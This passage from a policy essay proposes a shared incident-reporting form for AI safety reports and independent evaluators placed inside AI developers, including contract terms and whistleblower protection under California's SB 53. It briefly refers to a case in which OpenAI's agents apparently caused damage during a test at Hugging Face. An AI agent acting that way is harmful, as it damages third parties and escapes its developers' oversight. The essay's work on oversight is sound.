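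The states could agree on one reporting form almost immediately. They might not need a new system to exchange the reports. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry them securely.

But these four answers would be of little use to other defenders, because they need not include the model's version, the attacker's method or the tools that an agent could reach. The JCDC playbook's voluntary checklist includes all three. A developer could obey the law and still leave other companies unable to search for the same attack.

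CISA's new general form, released on 9 November, is more detailed. It covers the type of attack and uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems, to describe the attacker's behaviour. If CISA added a short AI section using ATLAS, MITRE's equivalent catalogue for AI systems, the form could be used for CIRCIA, state and voluntary reports. The company would tick the laws that apply, and the system would send each authority only the information that authority is entitled to see.

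A shared form would not align the deadlines, but a company could meet most of them by sending a brief first notice within 72 hours and adding details later. Both state laws already allow developers to amend their reports. Someone must also read the reports, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's work for years.

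### Evaluators inside the company

A reporting form won't include anything the developer fails to notice or decides not to mention. An independent evaluator with access similar to an employee's might find it. Bank regulators already do this by keeping examiners in the offices of the largest American banks.

In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research challenged OpenAI's account of why its agents acted as they did, but the two groups became involved only after the damage was done. An evaluator with standing access to alerts and staff discussions could have asked in June why the test was still running.

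Access alone would not turn an evaluator into a source of warnings. Bank examiners work for the government and can require changes, whereas an evaluator that depends on the developer's permission may hesitate to embarrass it. The contract should say:

- which systems and internal messages the evaluator can see without asking each time
- that the developer may remove passwords, trade secrets and customers' details from a report but may not block it
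- when the evaluator may warn a victim or the government directly, for example if the developer has done nothing for 24 hours
- what happens if the developer withdraws access

The third item needs particular care in California because SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees, so they probably do not cover a visiting evaluator who works for somebody else. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but an evaluator who had signed a strict confidentiality agreement could be sued for doing so. Legislators could fix this by extending the protection to outside evaluators.

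Evaluators may also miss things. A few people cannot read the logs of thousands of agents, and evaluators who work every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions.
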